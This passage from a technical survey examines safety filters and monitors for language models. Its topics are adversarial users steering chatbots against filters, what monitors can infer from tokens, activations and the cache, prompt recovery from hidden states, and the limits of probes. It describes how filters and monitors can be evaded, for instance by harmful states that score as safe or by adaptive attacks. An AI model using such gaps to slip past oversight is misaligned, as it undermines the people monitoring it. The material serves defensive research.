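A designer can also leave the text, the activations and the cache alone and change how the decoder samples. Farid tested this on repetition loops, in which a model writes the same phrase again and again. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the logit of the token that continues the loop and that of its strongest competitor. If we ignore all other tokens, the decoder leaves the loop at a given step with probability

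$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/\tau}} \approx e^{-\Delta/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. This has the same form as the Arrhenius law for a particle that escapes from a well through random motion. With $\Delta = 5$, the chance is about 1 in 150 per step at $\tau = 1$ and about 1 in 1,270 at $\tau = 0.7$. To escape within $N$ steps, the decoder needs a temperature of roughly $\Delta / \ln N$, which is 1.09 for 100 steps and 0.54 for 10,000. In GPT-2 and Pythia, Farid found that $\Delta$ grows as the loop repeats and then levels off.

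He derived three controllers for GPT-2 from this analysis. One raises the temperature when a loop begins, another returns to the point in the text where the loop started, and the third uses feedback to adjust the temperature continuously. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

Farid explains that the trap is stored in the context, while the controllers act on the noise. A higher temperature helps the decoder pick a different token, but the repeated phrases remain in the text, and the model still attends to them. Returning to an earlier point deletes the repetitions but leaves the passage that led into the loop, so the model may well loop again. If this explanation is right, a better controller would have to change the part of the state that holds the trap, for example by editing the context or the cache. Farid lists the problem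 as open.

### When the user and the filter both have inputs

A safety filter needs controllability because it can keep the model in a safe set only if its inputs can steer the model far enough. But controllability is also a danger, since if prompts can bring a chatbot to any meaning, users can bring it to harmful ones.

Soatto and colleagues write this as a system with two inputs,

$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k, v_k),$$

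where the user chooses $u_k$ and the designer's safeguard chooses $v_k$ after seeing it. An adversarial user tries to reach a toxic state in as few turns as possible, and the safeguard tries to delay this while changing harmless conversations as little as it can. They expect no tractable solution for current chatbots. As an approximation, they suggest simulating the conversation forward and intervening when the estimated chance of a toxic ending is too high, well before the text itself becomes toxic.

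A one-dimensional example shows what determines the outcome of such a contest. Let $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + v_k$, starting at $x = 0$, with the safe set $-1 \le x \le 1$. The user can choose any $u$ between −2 and 2.

- If $v$ has the same range and the safeguard moves second, it can choose $v = -u$ and stay at 0 forever.
- If $v$ can only lie between −1 and 1, the user wins in two turns by choosing 2 each time, since the best replies lead to 1 and then to 2.
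- If the safeguard has to fix $v$ in advance, the user wins in one turn, even when both have the same range.

A system prompt is an input of the last kind, because the designer writes it before the user types anything. Activation edits, cache edits and token removals can all respond to what the user wrote, and on a hosted model only the operator can make them. This exclusive access is the designer's main advantage. It disappears when a model's weights are public, because anyone can then run the model without the safeguard.

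The choice of input also determines how much prompts can undo. Bhargava and colleagues found that prompts of four or fewer tokens could turn some of a model's least likely next tokens into its most likely ones. So a designer can't assume that a harmful token is improbable on every prompt because it is improbable on ordinary ones. But if a filter removes the token from the list of candidates, no prompt can make the model output it.

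The filter still has to identify which tokens to remove, and the user's text also affects which ones it identifies. An attacker needs to reach only one harmful state that the filter scores as safe, which is much easier than controlling the model. This may explain why BarrierSteer protected Gemma-2-9B much better against static attacks than against adaptive ones.

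## What can a monitor infer from tokens, hidden states or the cache?

An attacker benefits when a harmful state looks harmless to a safety filter, and how often that can happen depends on what the filter observes. A *monitor* is any component that reads signals from a running model. A safety filter contains a monitor and also acts on what it reads. For each token GPT-2-small writes, a text monitor receives one of 50,257 symbols, a logit monitor 50,257 scores, a monitor at one layer 768 numbers, and a cache monitor 18,432 numbers. In an unedited model, all of these come from the same text, so more numbers do not necessarily mean more information.

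### The starting state and the current state

Observability, introduced in the first section, is about whether a monitor can work out the state at the start of the observation. A system is *reconstructible* if the monitor can work out the current state. When the rule is deterministic and the inputs are known, observability implies reconstructibility, because the monitor can run the rule forward from the starting state. The converse fails because different starting states can lead to the same current state, so a monitor that knows the current state may not be able to work out the starting one.

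Suppose a model's window holds only three tokens, initially either "two plus two" or "legs per horse". In both cases the model writes "four", then a full stop, then "Next". These three tokens now fill the window, so a monitor that saw them can determine the current state. It can't determine which question came first from these tokens or any later ones, because the model retains no trace of the question.

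Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, turned this into a theorem. Their state is the sliding window of the last $C$ tokens. After $t$ steps, the last $t$ tokens in the window are the outputs that the monitor has already seen:

$$\text{known after } t \text{ steps: } x_{C-t+1}, \dots, x_C \qquad (t < C).$$

After $C$ steps, the monitor can infer the whole window from the tokens it has seen. If it also saw the starting text, it can infer the state at every step. The proof only tracks which tokens are in the window, so it would work for any rule that writes its visible output into its own memory.

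A monitor knows GPT-2-small's whole window once the model has written 1,024 tokens. With a 128,000-token window, this takes 128,000 tokens, and most conversations end long before that. The half of the theorem that covers a known starting text is therefore the useful one.

### "Mental states" and "feelings"

Liu and colleagues distinguish the token window from the activations that the model computes from it. They argue that the window is only a copy of the data, and they reserve the term "mental state" for the activations, which also depend on the particular model. They define a "feeling" as a trajectory of these activations evoked by an input or by the model's own output. They adapted this definition from the American Psychological Association's dictionary, removing what they considered inconsistent.

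Liu and colleagues use "feelings" as a formal label for different activation trajectories that produce the same text, so that a reader of the text could not tell them apart. If the monitor knows the whole window and the model is deterministic, only one trajectory fits the text, so the model has no "feelings" in this sense. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they are not suggesting that language models are sentient.

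They also prove that a model can be neither observable nor reconstructible if it feeds a continuous vector back into itself instead of a token. The first theorem allows any deterministic feedback, so this result can hold only if the monitor sees less than the model feeds back. The proof meets this condition by keeping the visible output constant while the hidden vector varies.

### Hidden prompts

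The argument about the window fails if the system prompt is hidden from the user. The prompt always stays at the front of the context and never appears in the output, so waiting longer doesn't reveal it.

Liu and colleagues measured how much ambiguity this creates in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They placed a hidden component before a visible prompt, usually a sentence from a film review, and let the model write up to 100 tokens with greedy decoding. They then grouped the settings of the hidden component that led to identical text. The table gives the largest group as a share of all settings tried.

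| Hidden component | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| One fixed vector, the average of ten random tokens | 70% | 15% |
| A vector rewritten at each step from the model's $m$ likeliest next tokens, with $m$ unknown | 80% | 30% |

GPT-2 produced the same text for about 35 of the 100 candidate tokens in the first row. A monitor that read all of this text could not tell which of the 35 was present.

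A better choice of visible prompt can narrow down the possible hidden tokens. Liu and colleagues optimised the visible prompt so that different hidden tokens would lead to different GPT-2 outputs, and the largest group of hidden tokens that gave the same output fell to about 1 percent of 1,000 candidates. However, their optimised prompt is a continuous vector, which no user could type, and each hidden component is only one token long. A real system prompt influences the text more, but it also has far more possible contents.

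Almost all of the ambiguity arises when the decoder turns logits into a token. Different hidden settings nearly always produced different sequences of logits, even when the text was the same, so a monitor with access to the logits could have told most of the settings apart.

Researchers have also trained models to guess a prompt from outside the target model. *PTP* (2026) trains an inverse language model to predict the *previous* token. It preserves the meaning of prompts well, but its exact recovery of tokens depends on access to the target's tokenizer and on how closely the two models match. Knowing roughly what a hidden prompt is about may be enough for an audit, but a filter that has to forecast the next token needs more information.

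Liu and colleagues showed that outputs can match for a while and then diverge, so clean text so far doesn't show which hidden state the model is in. Confusing two hidden prompts would be harmless if they produced the same text forever.

Tool results have the same effect as hidden prompts. When an AI agent queries a database, the answer enters its context, but the user may see only the final reply. The database is also part of the larger system's state, and it may change without any token appearing. In the example of the forgotten yearly subscription, tomorrow's charge is in the outside world and not in the agent's recent history, so even a monitor with the complete cache cannot detect it.

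### Different prompts give different vectors

A monitor that reads the newest token's vector inside the model has an advantage over the text monitor, because attention has already mixed the hidden prompt and the tool results into that vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) addresses how much of them the vector retains. It proves that, with probability one over the random initial weights, the map from texts to the newest token's final vector is *injective*, meaning that different texts always give different vectors.

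Take two different texts $s$ and $s'$, and write the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$D(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

The proof assumes that every component of the network is *real-analytic*, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve drawn in a square. A single setting of the weights that separates the two texts rules out the first case. Such a setting is easy to construct, for example by making an attention head at the last position attend almost only to the first token where the texts differ.

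Random initial weights then miss the bad set with probability one, just as a randomly thrown dart misses a given curve. This holds for all pairs of texts at once because there are finitely many texts up to the context limit. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a gradient step cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so any finite amount of training preserves the property.

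The result does not contradict the toy collision in the section on token time, because that example used hand-picked embeddings. Collisions also occur if two vocabulary entries have exactly the same embedding. More importantly, rounding is not real-analytic. Von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to every layer in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, and points out that practical training moves the weights on a finite grid of floating-point numbers, where the measure-zero argument does not strictly apply. The theorem is a good reason to expect no collisions in a deployed model, but evidence that there are none has to come from tests.

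Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models. They set the threshold for a collision at a distance of 0.000001 and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 after the middle layer and 0.620 after the last.

In a harder test, every possible token was appended to each of the ten texts with the closest vectors. For Gemma 3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. That is ten times the number of pairs in Gemma's vocabulary, so the texts in each pair evidently differ only in their last token. The concern for a barrier filter is the opposite case, in which two long histories differ early and end in the same words. Neither test concentrates on such pairs.

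Language models are not invertible in the stricter sense that allows arbitrary vectors as inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that normalisation, attention and the MLPs each map some different vectors to the same output. Injectivity holds on the set of real texts, which are isolated points among those vectors.

### Recovering the text

If different texts always give different vectors, one vector determines the whole text, though this doesn't provide a way to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, finds the text quickly, but it needs the vectors of *every* position at some layer.

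SIPIT works from left to right. The first position's vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then fixes this token and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. Gradients suggest which candidates to try first. For a text of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, it needs at most

$$20 \cdot 50{,}257 \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

trials. Someone who had only the last vector and no better method would have to search among $50{,}257^{20} \approx 10^{94}$ texts.

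On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took 3,890 seconds. SIPIT also made no errors on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, trying less than 0.22 percent of the vocabulary per token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) tested a variant that takes 9.7 to 27.5 seconds per token, compared with 0.65 for the released SIPIT code, but can indicate when a reconstruction has failed without comparing it to the true text.

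Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from a single vector to future work. A filter like BarrierSteer, which uses one vector per token, could save the vector at each position and apply SIPIT to all of them. That would use the whole row of the grid, though, and an operator who can do that already has the text.

The cache is easier to read. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, so anyone with the model's weights can compute them for each vocabulary entry and look for the match. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that whoever stores hidden states is in effect storing the user's exact words, and should protect them accordingly.

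### Why injectivity does not rescue a barrier on one vector

If the map from text to the newest vector $h_t$ is injective, $h_t$ is in principle a state, because one can look up the text that produced it, as in the section on token time. Three problems keep this lookup from being a usable filter.

**Noise.** Let $m$ be the *margin*, the smallest distance between the vectors of any two texts in some set. Suppose that rounding moves each vector by at most $r$. By the triangle inequality, two vectors then remain at least

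$$m - 2r$$

apart. They cannot coincide as long as $r < m/2$. von Strauss shows that this limit is exact, since a larger disturbance can move the two closest vectors to their midpoint. SIPIT tolerates errors up to half of a similar margin, which it computes over the candidates for the next token.

For unrelated texts, the margin seems comfortable. In a small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained, 99 percent of test prompts were at least about 0.2 average vector lengths from their nearest neighbour. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much the vectors of larger models change when only the batch size changes. In bfloat16, the typical change was about 1 percent of the vector's length for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and half that for Gemma-3-4B.

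Coarser formats can use up the margin. When von Strauss rounded the stored vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits, no two prompts collided. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs did, mostly in the deeper layers. (The 4-bit models in Nikolaou and colleagues' tests had no collisions because only their weights were rounded. That changes the function, while the vectors it returns can still take finely spaced values.)

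An inverse is *badly conditioned* if small differences in the vector correspond to large differences in what the monitor is trying to infer. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves an extreme case. For certain pairs of texts that differ only in whether the last token is repeated once more, the final vectors become arbitrarily close as the text grows, until floating-point numbers cannot separate them. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that this case is very special, and explains that general results are harder to obtain for decoder-only models because the causal mask gives early tokens more influence than later ones.

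In the one-number model with a single attention layer, adding 1 to the embedding of one early token changes $h_t$ by $1/t$. After 200 tokens the difference is 0.005, which is less than the spacing of bfloat16 numbers between 1 and 2, so the original and changed texts may end up with the same stored value.

In a real model, an early token that barely affects the newest vector can still affect later ones, because attention can retrieve its information from the cache. For example, two conversations with the hotel's chatbot might differ only in an early line, which gives a guest's room as 214 in one and 216 in the other. Fifty messages later, the chatbot is discussing the weather, and its newest vector is probably similar in both conversations. When the user then asks for the room number, the model reads it from the cache, where the conversations have differed clearly all along, and the next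 vectors diverge. To distinguish the conversations before that question, a filter on the newest vector would have to detect a tiny difference.

Von Strauss tried to measure conditioning directly, by dividing the distance between two vectors by the number of tokens in which their texts differ. The smallest ratios shrank as contexts grew longer, which he takes to mean that longer texts are harder to tell apart. The measure may exaggerate this effect because it uses randomly chosen pairs of texts. These presumably differ at most positions, so longer texts give a larger divisor even if the distance stays the same. A better test would change one early token in a long text and follow the vectors through the next question that depends on it.

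*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a vector edited by activation steering almost surely matches no prompt, so a lookup for the matching prompt will almost surely fail. Prompts produce a countable set of vectors, and adding a steering vector to one of them has probability zero of producing another. This also holds for the usual kind of steering vector, the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts. If someone chooses the edit to match another prompt's vector, the match almost surely breaks at the next token.

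Mishra and colleagues tested this on three small models, with ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. SIPIT recovered the original prompts from unedited activations but failed at the first token on every edited one. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt. Given this reconstructed prompt, the model showed none of the steered behavior.

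For a barrier filter, this failure is worse than finding no text, because the reconstruction looks plausible but omits the filter's own intervention. A forecast based on it would describe the unedited model. The theorem rules out only exact matches and does not cover rounding, although a test on a model with 4-bit weights gave the same result.

### Reading safety off a vector

A monitor usually needs only the answer to one question, such as whether the reply is about to reveal a secret, not the whole text. The common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation vector's entries and compares it with a threshold.

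Information can be present in a vector and still be out of a linear probe's reach. Let one entry $a$ be 1 if the chatbot's reply contains guest A's room number and −1 if it contains guest B's. Let another entry $b$ be 1 if A is asking and −1 if B is. The reply is safe when $a = b$. For any linear score $s(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$,

$$s(1,1) + s(-1,-1) = 2c = s(1,-1) + s(-1,1).$$

To separate the cases, a linear score would need a positive sum over the two safe cases and a negative sum over the two unsafe ones, but the two sums are equal. The product $ab$ separates the cases perfectly, and a probe with a hidden layer could learn it. When a probe fails, injectivity therefore implies that the information is still in the vector, but not how to read it.

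How well probes work depends on the property and on where one looks. LiSeCo's classifiers for toxicity and sentiment stopped improving at around layer 8, and other properties have different profiles:

- **Language of the text.** *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found a jump in accuracy of about 76 percentage points between the embeddings and layer 1, and accuracy above 90 percent in all later layers. Linear probes were within one point of nonlinear ones.
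- **Remaining length of the answer.** In *How Much is Left?* (2026), probes on Qwen3-4B solving school math problems had large errors in early layers. The error fell through the middle of the network and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. A probe that read all layers together did better than one at any single layer.
- **Preferences between tasks.** *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared positions near the end of the user's message. The best one for Gemma-3-27B was the marker that closes the user's turn, and for Qwen-3.5-122B it was the last token before the answer. Averaging over all the words of the task worked noticeably worse on Gemma.

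A designer therefore can't assume that the layer and position that work for one model or property will work for another. The all-layers probe also does better than single-layer probes, so a filter that reads only one layer loses readable information, even where that layer's vector is in principle a complete state.

Khatri also trained probes at the last token of a text and at the fifth, tenth and twentieth tokens that the models generated after it. Accuracy ranged from 74 to 87 percent for classifying film reviews as positive or not, and from 91 to 99 percent for detecting spam messages, depending on the token position and type of probe.

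Rounding on its own changed few probe verdicts, fewer than the margins above might suggest. A verdict depends only on which side of a boundary a vector falls, and few vectors lie close to the boundary. Between two runs on the same prompt, 0.076 percent of Khatri's verdicts changed. After the models had generated text, 0.12 to 0.15 percent of verdicts changed where the two runs had produced the same tokens, but 12.9 percent changed where the tokens differed. In bfloat16, changing the batch size was enough to make a quarter of the runs diverge by the twentieth token. An operator who wants reproducible verdicts therefore has to make the generated text reproducible first.

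### What access each filter needs

A filter must be able to read its chosen state and change something. The table lists what each filter from the earlier sections reads and changes.

| What the filter treats as the state | What it has to read | What it changes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation | The user's messages, and replies if it uses them | Which messages get through | Hidden prompts, tool results, activation edits |
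| Full token string | Everything in the context, plus next-token probabilities | The choice of token | Activation edits and evicted cache entries |
| Newest vector at one layer | That vector, during every forward pass | The vector or the choice of token | Differences that the vector records only faintly |
| Cache and pending token | Keys and values in all layers | Cache entries, activations or the choice of token | The world outside the model |

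Only a monitor that reads tokens can work from outside the model, as Hu and colleagues' dialogue filter does. To use BarrierSteer, an outside company would need to read and overwrite the hidden state at layer 20 while the model runs, and train new barriers for each model.

A model's operator can record the full token string, including system prompts and tool results. This takes a few bytes per token and removes the ambiguity that Liu and colleagues measured. The operator can also log every activation edit and eviction, since these are its own actions. The text and this log, together with the weights and decoder settings, determine the cache up to rounding, so a monitor does not have to infer the recorded information from 768 numbers.
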